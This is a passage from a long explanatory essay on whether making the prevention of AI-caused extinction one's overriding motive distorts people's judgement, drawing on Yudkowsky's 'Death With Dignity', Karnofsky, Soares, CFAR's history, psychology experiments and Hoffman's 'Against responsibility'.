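Yudkowsky applied these ideas in his essay of 1 April 2022, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", after he had come to believe that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve the alignment problem in time. According to a comment that he and Soares endorsed, the only jokes in the essay were its title and the closing claim that it was an April Fool's joke.

He proposes that people try to help humanity die with more dignity, and measures dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit. Raising the probability from one in a million to two in a million adds almost exactly one bit, as does raising it from a third to a half. If only people now alive are counted, the first increase saves an expected 8,000 lives and the second 1.3 billion.

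The odds rise whenever the probability does, so someone who knows how each of her options would affect the probability would rank them in the same order by either measure. But small improvements now feel like achievements. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short commentary, interprets the idea as a way around people's tendency to do nothing when a goal looks out of reach.

Much of the essay warns against clever schemes, such as assuming that a plan will work because everyone will die if it doesn't. Yudkowsky says that people who do this rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being true, someone who makes five is planning for a world with a probability of one in 100,000. She also takes resources from people who could have made use of unexpected good luck.

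For similar reasons, he opposes lying to keep people calm or raise money. If good people lied, nobody could treat their word as evidence, and they would struggle to coordinate on any real chance of survival. MIRI took a similar position in its 2024 strategy update, which put policy and communications ahead of research and described candid communication as generally "a good default", wording that allows for exceptions.

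Yudkowsky also thinks that some people should not be consequentialists. If someone suggests robbing a bank to help the poor, certain people immediately think of the insurance costs, the loss of trust, and what would happen if everyone did it. Others see only the money reaching the poor, and he tells them to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour. This resembles Sidgwick's division between the few who calculate and the many who follow rules, although Yudkowsky states it openly. But people who overlook indirect effects are also likely not to notice that they do.

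He describes himself as "relatively safe" to be around, because he knows that no extreme and unethical act would save the world. Whether he stays safe to be around therefore depends partly on whether he keeps believing that. He also tells readers not to take the essay as a promise to "play nice".

One commenter wanted to reconsider desperate measures and thought an extra one in 100,000 chance of success would justify breaking moral rules. The commenter's ideas included halting the supply of computer chips and putting an electrode in a researcher's brain so that a colleague could reward good work with pleasure. Another participant, apparently Yudkowsky, asked whether the plan was to do the bad thing and then almost certainly die anyway. Others added that when people estimate such small gains, they often mistake a harmful action for a helpful one.

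Another commenter suspected that people were using unintended consequences as an excuse. Those who dislike breaking rules can keep listing possible side effects until the total favours obedience, and then stop looking. This complaint is fair, and it is the reverse of Yudkowsky's own complaint about people who always want looser rules. But someone who wrongly keeps a rule can often change her mind later, which is not possible after wrongly killing a person.

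Some readers agreed with the aim but found the framing depressing. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but questions whether talk of dying will help. In card games, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win her the game. This image is more cheerful, but a player who keeps assuming she will draw the right card is making the mistake that Yudkowsky describes. A commenter on his essay suggested that people try different attitudes and keep whichever works for them, which seems sensible if the attitude is only a tool.

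### Working without guilt

Yudkowsky's injunctions limit what people may do for the cause but don't restrict their motive, and in "Something to Protect" he had recommended a very strong one. Soares was more concerned with the motive. In the introduction to his series *Replacing guilt*, he describes people who feel guilty whenever they stop working before they collapse from exhaustion. He considers guilt an unhealthy and inefficient motive and thinks it is especially common among effective altruists.

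His remedy in *Not because you “should”* is to stop doing things out of obligation. If a person stops forcing herself to clean her messy room, she may discover that she doesn't care about the mess and can leave it. Or some part of her may want a clean room, and she will find a time to clean it because she wants to. In another example, someone ill thinks that she must collect her medicine or be a bad person. She could instead remember her reason for collecting it, which is that she would feel better at work.

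Someone who doesn't mind a messy room usually has to live in it themselves, but people who find that they don't care about extinction leave the danger to everyone else. Soares is betting that most of his readers do care, and that they will work better once they stop punishing themselves. That is plausible for people who have already chosen such work, but it gives someone who feels neither guilt nor interest no reason to start.

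Soares replaces the guilt but still recommends choosing by results. The summary of *Replacing Guilt* says that "we will be measured only by what actually happens", and advises people to choose the available action that seems most likely to lead to a good future. A person could follow this advice without dread or self-reproach and still talk herself into a harmful scheme, so she would need something like Yudkowsky's injunctions as well.

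### When a whole movement has the same goal

Karnofsky argues in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) that a goal one careful person can handle may be dangerous when thousands adopt it. Maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it. He considers this a terrible idea unless one is very sure of having chosen the right thing, though he had long thought that nobody could reasonably object to doing the most good possible. Effective altruists disagree about what the right thing is. Some think the future will be better the more people it contains, and others think almost the opposite. The two groups would be enemies if they pursued their aims without restraint.

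He also worries about honesty. Suppose that 80 per cent of a movement's members decide that honesty has the best results, and 20 per cent decide that it doesn't. An outsider who deals with five random members then has a 67 per cent chance of meeting at least one willing to deceive her. The honest members may also find honesty less worthwhile when so many others lie.

Someone could reply that a person who maximised correctly would foresee all this and be honest. Karnofsky mostly agrees that dishonesty would be bad for the goals effective altruists are likely to have. But he doubts that any argument to that effect is strong enough to convince nearly everyone, and an unconvinced minority can do great damage. So someone can consistently believe in a goal and think that promoting it widely would make it harder to achieve. Karnofsky also thinks honesty is partly good in itself, which brings him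 close to the plural view.

The first commenter to push back thought effective altruists face stronger pressure towards moderation than towards extremes, because they want to be liked, want ordinary family lives, and fear embarrassing one another. Another Effective Altruism Forum commenter argued that people who maximise will shape the world more than those who hold back. In the essay, Karnofsky was fairly confident that most effective altruists were too reasonable to fall into these traps. He later wrote that he would be less reassuring after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's best-known supporters.

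### Whether the rules can hold

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to obey a rule while knowing that breaking it would do more good. If the researcher puts survival first, it seems odd for her to report the flaw in the institute's plans when she is convinced that staying silent would lower the risk.

A researcher can follow a rule against deception because she cares about humanity's survival. Similarly, a pilot flying through cloud ignores her own sense of balance and follows her instruments because she wants above all to keep the plane level. She would be in danger if she made an exception whenever she felt sure, because pilots who have lost their sense of direction often feel sure. The rule against deception likewise helps the researcher most when she is convinced that deception is justified. The analogy is imperfect, since the instruments measure whether the plane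 is level, while the rule does not measure whether humanity will survive.

Rules also create opportunities that would not exist without them. LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* gives the example of a would-be murderer who confesses to a priest only because priests never testify. If priests made an exception for murder, such people would stop confessing, and the priests would learn nothing they could use. In *Seq Rerun Prices or Bindings*, a reader makes a similar point about Yudkowsky. A sufficiently rational person would presumably tell him about a dangerous biotechnology project only if they expected him to keep his word, so keeping it would be his best chance of saving the world. But as the reader notes, this reasoning protects only people who can predict what he will do. It gives him no reason to keep his word to someone who trusts him by mistake, if nobody will ever find out.

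The rule that ends don't justify means is harder to defend when the stakes are high. A commenter on *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* asked how we would know that Yudkowsky was not just recoiling from his own slogan, "shut up and multiply", which seems to imply that we should kill 10,000 people for a 10 per cent chance of saving a million. Another replied by citing Stalin and Mao. Their record is evidence of how such reasoning tends to turn out, but it does not show that the rule should hold however high the stakes.

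In the earlier illustration, a person who thinks she has found an exception to the rule is right about once in 51 times. If the harmful act would kill ten people but has that chance of saving all eight billion, it saves about 157 million lives in expectation, so a high rate of error is not enough to justify keeping the rule.

Someone else in the same discussion answered that the more lives are at stake, the more important it is not to trust what only seems likely to work. This is right if mistakes also do more harm as the stakes rise, and they often do. A failed attempt to save the world could start a war, or discredit everyone who warns about AI. Suppose that a scheme raises the chance of survival by one percentage point if it works and lowers it by a twentieth of a point if it fails. One success and 50 failures would then lower the chance by 1.5 points overall. With 50 failures for every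 success, the rule is worth keeping if each failure lowers humanity's chance of survival by more than a fiftieth of the amount a success raises it.

Someone who has given up on every plan except her own is the most likely to abandon the rule. She may argue that if humanity's chance of survival is only one in a million, a failure can hardly make things worse. But her reasons for thinking that other plans will fail probably apply to hers as well. And if she thought her scheme had a 2 per cent chance of adding a percentage point to the odds of survival, she would have to put those odds above one in a million while the scheme was available.

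## Does making it the main motive distort judgement?

Several veterans of AI-risk work think that people who care about preventing extinction above all else often fail to see the flaws in their own plans. They have suggested various ways the motive could cause this, and some of their evidence comes from observing themselves.

### Changing one's mind but not one's plans

People told the safety researcher who expected alignment to be easy that he should carry on for the sake of the last 1 per cent. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* tells this story to raise the concern that a constant sense of urgency makes it harder to respond to evidence. If no estimate of the danger would change what someone does, they have little reason to get the estimate right.

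The advice may have been sound, though. Suppose the researcher's work would remove one part in 100,000 of the risk from AI. When he put the risk at 50 per cent, the work saved 40,000 existing lives in expectation. Now that he puts it at 1 per cent, the work saves 800, and he should leave if another career would save 2,000. But if he also counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people, the work saves a billion lives, and he should stay even if the risk is a thousand times smaller than he now thinks. So the advice follows from the priority view, but that view makes his estimate of the risk almost irrelevant to his decision.

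A better argument for staying was that few people expect alignment to be easy, as the first person to reply to the post pointed out. The post's writer agreed that a private hunch should not be anyone's final view. If the researcher gives equal weight to his own estimate of 1 per cent and to his colleagues' average of 30, he ends up at about 15 per cent, which is a good reason to keep working. The people he talked to questioned his confidence, but they also implied that he should stay even if he was right. He could test whether his beliefs still guide him by deciding in advance what probability would make him leave.

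The post's writer also thinks that people plan too much for one particular future, in which AI arrives soon, its abilities leap suddenly and alignment does not come by default. Expecting that future makes uncooperative plans that require sacrifices attractive, such as a single project that has to win. The writer considers this the thinking behind OpenAI. If any of the three assumptions is false, more cooperative plans tend to do better. If, for illustration, each assumption had an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, all three would hold in one case out of eight. The writer sees serious dangers in the other seven cases too, including war, which is a reason not to plan for that one case alone.

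### When explaining turns into recruiting

Anyone who mainly wants to prevent extinction has a reason to say whatever makes listeners act. In 2019 Taylor published an essay, "The AI Timelines Scam". As Davis summarised it for Metz in August 2025, she argued that people have an incentive to invent reasons for expecting AGI soon, because a short timeline makes their projects look important. He mentioned the essay to show that many people in the community doubted dramatic forecasts such as "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. He said he did not know whether Taylor had since changed her mind.

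Readers of the transcript Davis published discussed a related worry about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, turn out not to be the superintelligence Yudkowsky was warning about, people may conclude that he raised a false alarm. The real danger could then arrive five or fifteen years later, when nobody is listening. One commenter wished someone prominent would endorse the book's warning while saying publicly that they expect AGI to take a long time.

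Vassar thought that raising alarm had brought people more fame than being accurate. He told Metz that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made ridiculous-sounding predictions that came true, yet Yudkowsky had become more famous without a similar record. In Vassar's words, "the beta on doomerism is greater than the alpha on correct prediction". Investors use "beta" for gains that come from a rising market and "alpha" for gains that come from skill.

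But an incentive to exaggerate does not show that a forecast is exaggerated. Davis recalled Vassar saying in 2025 that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, was probably producing bogus figures, because real progress on that scale would have led to more impressive products. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. For the best public models, that length has risen from about one hour in March 2025 to many hours. So far, the people who expected rapid progress have been closer to right than those who suspected their motives.

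A better sign of distortion is how someone treats evidence on each side. Davis reminded Metz of a principle from the Sequences, that people who look for flaws only in arguments they dislike become more wrong with every new kind of flaw they learn to spot. An advocate who publicises the evidence against her own forecast passes this test, however alarming the forecast is. By the same standard, a frightening book is not dishonest if its authors believe what it says. Vassar said that Yudkowsky wrote it partly because cab drivers and shop workers had responded more sensibly to the argument than educated people had, but choosing a receptive audience is compatible with telling it the truth.

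### Arguments that can support anything

In *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asks how hard it is to abuse a style of reasoning to defend something one has already decided to do. He compares this to falsifiability in science. A style of argument that can justify anything gives no real support to any conclusion.

One of Buterin's examples is a politician who wants to remove an ethnic minority from the country. The politician calls this a grim one-time act that would make the economy grow half a percentage point faster, so that after 500 years the country would be twelve times richer than otherwise. The arithmetic is correct, since 1.005 to the power of 500 is about 12. A philosopher could attack the premises, such as by asking why growth would rise at all. Buterin thinks it is usually more realistic to notice that the politician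 hated the minority first and found the argument afterwards.

He thinks arguments from the long term are especially easy to abuse, because the future is so far away that someone can tell a story in which almost any action turns out well. Low interest rates similarly make distant profits look valuable to investors. Dentacoin, a cryptocurrency for the dental industry, was once worth more than $1.8 billion.

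Astronomical stakes make the problem worse. If 10¹⁶ future lives depend on human survival, an action that raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion saves a million lives in expectation. Nobody can tell whether an action would raise the chance by that much or lower it, so its supporters and opponents can each assume whichever effect favors their side.

Buterin still supports thinking about the long term. Nobody would build roads or educate children without thinking ahead, and he opposes undoing blockchain transactions whenever a hacker steals money, since each reversal would permanently damage the system's credibility. A LessWrong summary of *Galaxy brain resistance* lists two of his defences, neither of which requires caring less about extinction: holding firm moral principles that clever reasoning cannot override, and avoiding incentives that would distort one's thinking.

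AI safety may have its own example. According to *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, people in the field began to justify their projects by the good they would do for the world, and almost any project could be justified this way. Colleagues described WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as alignment work because a model that looks things up may be more honest. Much of its code then went into ChatGPT, which drew billions of dollars into building more powerful AI.

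Many of these defences relied on the idea of an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that someone could exploit all at once. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, argued that using up these improvements early would make later progress slower and less abrupt. The essay objects that others made the same case for speeding up investment, algorithms and public awareness of AI. Each assumed that something else would hold progress back, so together they found reasons to accelerate nearly everything.

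The writer admits to having been part of this. On rereading an old post that criticised the community's attitude to AI companies, the writer found they had downvoted it, probably for fear it would alienate OpenAI.

This is useful testimony, but it comes from one participant looking back, and Christiano disputes part of it. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without the training method he helped to develop, in which people rate a model's answers. The overhang argument might also be correct, regardless of why people found it attractive. The essay's writer still considers alignment researchers more earnest about their effect on the world than any other community of similar size, and says that this kind of reasoning did not guide MIRI's research. If so, a strong wish to prevent extinction caused the problem only when combined with a habit of justifying each project by effects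 that nobody could check.

### Status or fear

Wei Dai and Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, have argued about why people who want to save the world from AI so often seem to make things worse. In comments on LessWrong, Dai blamed status, suggesting that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wanted to be the heroes who saved the world, and that this was itself a cover for seeking power and status. He was gentler about Yudkowsky, whose plan to build a Friendly AI he had long opposed. Dai thought he was probably just as keen on status himself, but believed that Yudkowsky was also seeking status through heroism, while he sought it through careful philosophical reasoning.

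Ngo agreed that some founders of AI companies wanted to be heroes, but thought Dai had stopped asking questions too soon. He believes an extremely strong drive to change the world usually comes from an emotional problem, and that fear makes people chase status to a harmful degree. *From fear to excitement* (Ngo, 2023) had begun a twelve-post series on how people could replace fear with excitement as a motive, partly by learning to trust themselves.

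Dai read the series and remained sceptical. The only example he found in it was Ngo himself, and he could not tell whether an outsider would have noticed any change. He also worried about people caring less about status, since much of ordinary morality depends on concern for what others think.

The two explanations are compatible, because Ngo describes a possible cause of the behaviour that Dai describes. But they suggest different remedies. If Dai is right, a community can improve its members' judgement by admiring careful work more than bold rescues, whereas on Ngo's account a frightened person may keep making the same mistakes even when her friends applaud caution.

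Neither man can observe Altman's or Musk's motives, and both explanations are too easy to fit to events afterwards. A founder who trusts nobody else to build AI safely might want glory, be afraid, or have judged her rivals reasonably. People who want to be admired for saving lives can still become good surgeons. The wish to be a hero does most harm when observers can't tell until years later whether an action was a rescue or a disaster, which is usually the case with AI.

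### What happened at CFAR

The best-documented case is CFAR, because Salamon has written at length about what she thinks went wrong there. She joined the field in 2008, when by her estimate it had the equivalent of about five full-time workers. CFAR started running workshops in 2012 and officially favoured no particular cause.

On 3 December 2016, CFAR announced that it would focus on people working on existential risk, and on AI safety in particular. Its staff cared a great deal about the subject, and they thought it was held back more by poor collective thinking than by a shortage of supporters. They promised "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", meaning that they would help people to think accurately about AI instead of spreading a message. (The Brier score measures the error in probability forecasts, so lower is better, and a mathematically minded reader complained that nobody should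 want to boost it.)

Some readers expected the new focus to harm the teaching. One feared that students would feel pressure to accept that AI safety was important before they had thought it through. This reader would have preferred a separate organisation for the AI work. A donor predicted that staff would discover and promote only methods of reasoning that supported their cause. The donor added that hardly anyone can measure progress on AI risk, so it would be hard to tell whether the methods worked.

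Salamon wanted to avoid this by valuing good thinking for itself. She proposed the slogan "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" in a comment on *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a “cause-neutral” mission*, a claim posted by Stephanie Zolayvar (2016), but admitted that she had not worked out how to express the idea clearly. It resembles Railton's example of a man who is happier when he loves someone for her own sake, and it has the same difficulty, because the further goal may start to determine which truths seem worth finding.

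By January 2020, Salamon thought that some of CFAR's work had gone wrong in roughly this way. *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (Salamon, 2020) separates problems that teach people about the world from problems that teach them to obscure it. A tutor who tries to find out why a pupil is confused is working on the first kind. The second kind includes learning how to prompt pupils into looking as though they understand, which makes it harder to tell whether they do.

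By then she had talked to a few hundred people who were coming to take superhuman AI seriously, and she guessed that the process was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, recognised some of this in himself. At university he would greet a friend by listing 10 to 15 possible topics and trying to rank them by usefulness. On his 20th birthday he gave his friends a half-hour presentation of his life plan, and a week later he realised that he had explained how to judge a plan but not how to think of one. He had picked the first career that passed his test, and it suited him badly. Pace still called these difficulties temporary and said the overall effect on his life was strongly positive.

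Salamon was more specific in CFAR's year-end update of December 2025. "I was scared about AI risk, all the time," she wrote. At workshops she paid most attention to guests who might do good safety research, give money or spread the community's ideas. She was too tired to take much interest in people who made things or did research in ways unfamiliar to CFAR's staff. She thinks she and other leaders passed this narrow taste on to former students.

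She also says that, because she claimed CFAR was run in the best possible way, whenever someone suggested an improvement it seemed she had to change her plans, refute the critic, or prevent such criticism in future, for instance by withholding information. From 2014 to 2020 she would panic when a serious public discussion cast doubt on CFAR, because she believed many of her staff would lose heart if even a few people said they were doing it wrong. By her own account, then, the cause gave her a reason to keep evidence from others.

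The panic began before the 2016 announcement, so the official change of mission cannot have been its main cause. The motive was also not the only influence on Salamon, who was exhausted. Most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, many of whom gave because CFAR found recruits for MIRI. A calm leader with the same donors might have favoured the same guests. Salamon's narrow taste in guests may also have served its purpose, since some went on to work at MIRI or helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

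After about five quiet years, CFAR announced new workshops in September 2025. Salamon says it no longer aims to recruit people for AI safety, and she would rather close it than go back to the old approach. All its instructors now work very part-time, partly so that they can consider closing CFAR without losing their income or their main source of meaning. Salamon wants people to rely on reasons they understand. She compares this to chess, where a player learns more when an opponent exploits her own mistakes than when she copies a friend's moves.

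One instructor at the November 2025 workshop reported liking the participants for the first time instead of feeling at war with them. This is encouraging, but the working hours and about a third of the teaching had changed as well as the motive. Some former colleagues doubted that CFAR should have reopened at all. Duncan Sabien, its former longtime curriculum director, objected strongly in public.

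### Experiments on dominant goals

In *Forgetting All Else* (2002), the psychologists James Shah, Ron Friedman and Arie Kruglanski reported six studies of how one goal can push others out of mind, which they called goal shielding. In a typical task, people named qualities or aims that mattered to them. A computer then briefly showed a word for one of these before testing how fast they recognised words for the others. Thinking of one goal slowed their recognition of the others, and the effect was stronger in people more committed to the first goal.

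People shielded their main goal more strongly from goals that served the same broader purpose, and less strongly from goals that helped the main one. If this holds outside the laboratory, an AI-risk advocate might find it easy to remember friends who support her work but hard to consider a rival way of preventing extinction. But shielding also helped people achieve the goal they were pursuing.

Kruglanski and colleagues built a wider theory on such findings in *On the Psychology of Extremism* (2021). They argue that people's needs normally restrain one another. A hungry person who also wants her neighbours' respect will not steal their dinner. When one need dominates, the others fade and stop constraining what people do. Kruglanski and colleagues call this motivational imbalance and apply the idea to extreme dieters and athletes as well as violent extremists.

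Their article mainly synthesizes earlier research. In one set of five studies, Catalina Kopetz and colleagues (2011) found that people with several goals in mind limited themselves to methods that suited all of them, but did so less as the main goal became more important. Strong commitment does not always have this effect. In *When Passion Makes the Heart Grow Colder*, Jocelyn Bélanger and colleagues (2013) found that people tended to suppress their other goals when their passion felt uncontrollable, but not when it fitted comfortably into their lives.

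In the most famous experiment on the subject, *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 trainee ministers at Princeton Theological Seminary one at a time to give a short talk in another building. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan and others about careers. The experimenters told each student he was early, on time or late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

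| What the experimenters told the student | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| He had a few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| He should go straight over | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| He was already late | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Of the students whose topic was the Good Samaritan, 53 per cent offered help, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Darley and Batson could not rule out chance as the explanation, but they had too few students to rule out a large effect either. They doubted that the hurried students were callous. Some had apparently not seen the situation as a moral decision, and others felt torn between the man in the doorway and the experimenter who was relying on them.

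Batson and colleagues tested the second explanation in 1978 with another 40 students. Being in a hurry made students less likely to help, mainly when they believed their part in the research was essential. Their situation is closer to that of someone who thinks humanity depends on her work, because they neglected one person out of duty to another.

These are small studies. If hurry had no effect, a gap as large as the one between the 10 late students and the 8 early ones would still appear about 4 per cent of the time. The shielding experiments rely on tiny differences in reaction time, and researchers have had trouble repeating related work. Christine Harris and colleagues (2013) failed twice to reproduce a finding that words about achievement improve people's performance on later tasks. But Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) combined 133 studies of how such cues affect behaviour and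 found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. That effect is fairly small and may partly reflect a tendency to publish successes.

None of the experiments tested people who had spent years worrying about AI. The students were hurried for only a few minutes, while an advocate has time to notice what she neglects and to ask friends to point it out. More importantly, the experiments measured attention and behaviour, not the accuracy of beliefs. A student who hurried past the man in the doorway might still have understood the parable very well. The research makes Salamon's account of her workshops more believable, since she describes overlooking people, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI-risk advocates overestimate the danger.

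### Why a strong motive could improve judgement

Someone who badly wants humanity to survive has a strong reason to find out what threatens it, because a comforting mistake could kill everyone. Yudkowsky, for example, wanted a good future enough to notice, by late 2002, that his plan for reaching it would probably have destroyed it.

Psychologists distinguish wanting the right answer from wanting a particular one. Ziva Kunda's review of the evidence, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), found that people who want to be accurate often think harder and rely less on first impressions, while people who want a particular answer still need to find reasons that seem reasonable. Advocates can want to know whether AI is dangerous and also want their years of work to have been worthwhile.

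High stakes seem to increase effort more than accuracy. In *Cognitive Biases*, Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that commonly lead people astray, such as judging a probability while forgetting how common something is. Students who could earn more than a month's income by answering correctly took about 40 per cent longer than students with no payment at stake, but did only slightly better, if at all. So caring more does little to help people who don't know how to find their mistakes. The experiment also doesn't support the claim that high stakes make people much less accurate.

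The strongest point in the advocates' favour is that people with more comfortable motives are also biased. Admitting that AI might kill everyone could oblige a person to change her career, alarm her family and sound odd to other people. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is a first-person account by someone who enjoyed effective altruism but found its concern with AI strange. To cope, the writer decided that the subject was too hard to understand and that other problems mattered more. Later, after reading two books and taking a course, the writer became afraid of concluding that AI risk did not matter. The writer did not want to settle the question in either period, at first because of comfort and later because of commitment.

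Doubters have made large mistakes about AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a former sceptic recalls dismissing a forecast of AGI by 2047 as ludicrously optimistic. The writer now thinks the safety community was right about the pace of progress and, if anything, expected too little. The writer treats the size of the risk as a separate question. That is fair, since someone can correctly predict an invention and still be wrong about whether it will kill people. But if devotion to the cause had badly damaged the community's judgement, the damage would probably have appeared in its forecasts of AI progress.

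### What would separate the two explanations

Some relevant evidence comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) about threats to humanity. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The specialists expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2030, and the superforecasters in about 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

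Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the less worried group underestimated it more. This counts against the idea that alarm leads people to exaggerate progress. But the more worried group, the specialists, also knew more about AI, and the tournament did not measure how central preventing extinction was to anyone's life.

A better test would compare committed advocates with equally knowledgeable people who have other motives. Both groups would forecast possible events in the coming year, some that would make AI look more dangerous and some that would make it look safer. The advocates should make smaller errors on both kinds of event if the motive improves their accuracy. If it distorts their judgement, they should overestimate the chance of the alarming events and underestimate the chance of the reassuring ones.

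Researchers could also plant the same mistake in two versions of a technical paper, one concluding that a safety method works and the other that it fails. Someone who mainly wants the truth should find the mistake equally often in each. Employees who own shares in AI companies would be worth testing too, since their bias may run the other way.

The life histories of former insiders are rougher evidence. If the motive sustained people's belief in the risk, those who gave up the motive should often become less worried. Worley stopped trying to be the one who saves the world but still thinks that AI threatens it. A few such cases prove little, particularly as people who lose both the motive and the belief may leave the community without writing about it. The motive may have more influence on people's beliefs about their own projects, which are harder to judge from outside and more painful to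 abandon. Salamon worked on CFAR for years before changing her mind in 2020 about what kinds of organisation could make things better.

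## Does taking responsibility for the world lead to seeking control over it?

Someone can judge the danger from AI accurately and still do harm by trying to manage it alone. Hoffman, in *Against responsibility* (2017), argues that people who feel personally responsible for the future of the universe will try to control it, however kind their intentions. He was writing about effective altruists in general. His argument runs roughly as follows:

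1. A person decides that she is responsible for everything that happens.
2. People try to control what they feel responsible for, so she tries to control everything, or backs someone who seems better placed to do it.
3. Nothing is then really her own. If the price of her coffee could feed a poor family for a day, she needs a reason to drink it. Nothing really belongs to anyone else either, so taking resources from people who use them badly looks like a duty.
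4. Other people become obstacles, even when they mean well, because their choices may spoil her plan.
5. She tells them simplified stories designed to make them act well, and keeps back facts that they might misuse.
6. They stop trusting her. Without their cooperation, she needs still more control.

Hoffman illustrates the third step with two donors. Alice gives to a society that cures rare diseases in cute puppies, and Bob gives to a charity that fights malaria. An onlooker who could move money between them would want Bob to have it. Hoffman sees no reason why Bob should think differently if Bob has given up any private right to his own money. His example of the fifth step is the philosopher Peter Singer's claim that a few hundred dollars can save a life. Hoffman says that Singer elsewhere admits the real cost is at least ten times higher, so the figure is used to get people to give and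 no longer to inform them of what saving a life costs.

He expects the plan of gaining power first and doing good afterwards to fail, because power is useful for almost any goal. People with all kinds of goals compete for it, and most never get as far as using it for what they wanted. Well-meaning people can't easily join forces, since anyone can claim to want power for the greater good. Even Roman emperors who divided the empire with close relatives often ended up as their rivals.

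The second step is the weakest. A parent is responsible for a teenager but gradually gives up control, because growing up requires it. When a reader pressed him, Hoffman accepted that a person can want unlimited influence without wanting to control outcomes in detail. He was warning against reducing other people's power to act so that more decisions go through oneself. The reader concluded that Hoffman did not object to heroic responsibility, since the hero of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel tries to win people over.

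But a parent can let go because teenagers survive most of their mistakes. It is much harder to leave other people free to make mistakes when one group's mistake could kill everyone. Hoffman's argument should therefore apply especially strongly to people who fear AI.

### Counting the same lives twice

Hoffman also says that if each person is responsible for everything, people will count the same results many times. Suppose a nurse and a driver run a vaccination trip that saves 100 lives, and neither could do it alone. Each can say that 100 people would have died without her, but together they saved only 100. Counting this way can lead them to choose badly. If each could save 60 people in a different job, they would save 120 if both switched. But each compares those 60 with the 100 who depend on her, so both stay.

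A commenter who defended consequentialism replied that this is a puzzle about who deserves credit, not a problem for the theory. The nurse and the driver only need to compare everything they could do as a pair. That is correct, but it requires them to talk honestly and trust each other, which Hoffman thinks people stop doing when they seek control.

The same commenter thought that rule consequentialism had answered Hoffman long ago. On this theory, people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. A rule that let people take Alice's money or mislead her for the greater good would make everyone less willing to cooperate, so the theory would rule it out. The commenter added that consequentialism holds people responsible only for what they can affect, and that other moral theories can be just as ruthless. The philosopher Peter Unger, for instance, has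 defended stealing to help the poor.

Hoffman agreed that rule consequentialism was promising, but said he was criticising what people around him did. He wished they would work through how to apply such rules to real decisions. The dispute then depends on how those people behave, and his evidence on that is mixed. He complained that GiveWell's impact page counted the money it had moved but not what donors would otherwise have done with it, though he noted in a footnote that GiveWell did look into this in its fuller annual report. He also thought it embarrassing that effective altruists advised a foundation worth $10 billion while GiveWell's top charities still lacked money. In 2026 Coefficient Giving promised $4.5 billion over three years for GiveWell's recommendations, which makes this look less like hoarding than it did in 2017.

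### From "someone is us" to a limited AI

The Singularity Institute is a better test, because for years it planned to build a machine powerful enough to determine humanity's future. Its early tax forms gave its mission as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to an AI-generated history of the organisation that a participant posted in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. By 2010 the mission was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and otherwise improve humanity's chances of survival.

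Yudkowsky set out the thinking behind the plan in his 2008 essay *What I Think, If Not Why*. He expected a self-improving AI to gain power very fast, perhaps within a week, though he thought his main argument would hold even if it took two years. By default, he thought, researchers with shallow insight would build it. The AI would change itself haphazardly and its values might drift, then freeze permanently once it learned to improve itself reliably. He wanted people with a deep understanding of the problem to build a Friendly AI instead.

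If he was right, very little else that anyone did would affect the distant future. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser, compares the situation to launching a probe towards solar systems that will soon be permanently out of reach. Events on Earth can then affect those systems only by changing what is in the probe. Someone who believes this and feels responsible for the whole future has a strong reason to want control over what goes into it.

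In the video that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky says his job is to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then to build one. His reasoning was "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Muehlhauser was less sure that the institute should attempt this, and when they revised its bylaws in early 2013, the two men compromised on a new mission to do research, raise awareness, advise others and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser hoped it would not be necessary. He noted that few people gave a non-profit much chance of building the first AI, but he worried that the world's elites would ignore the problem until it was too late to solve the mathematics.

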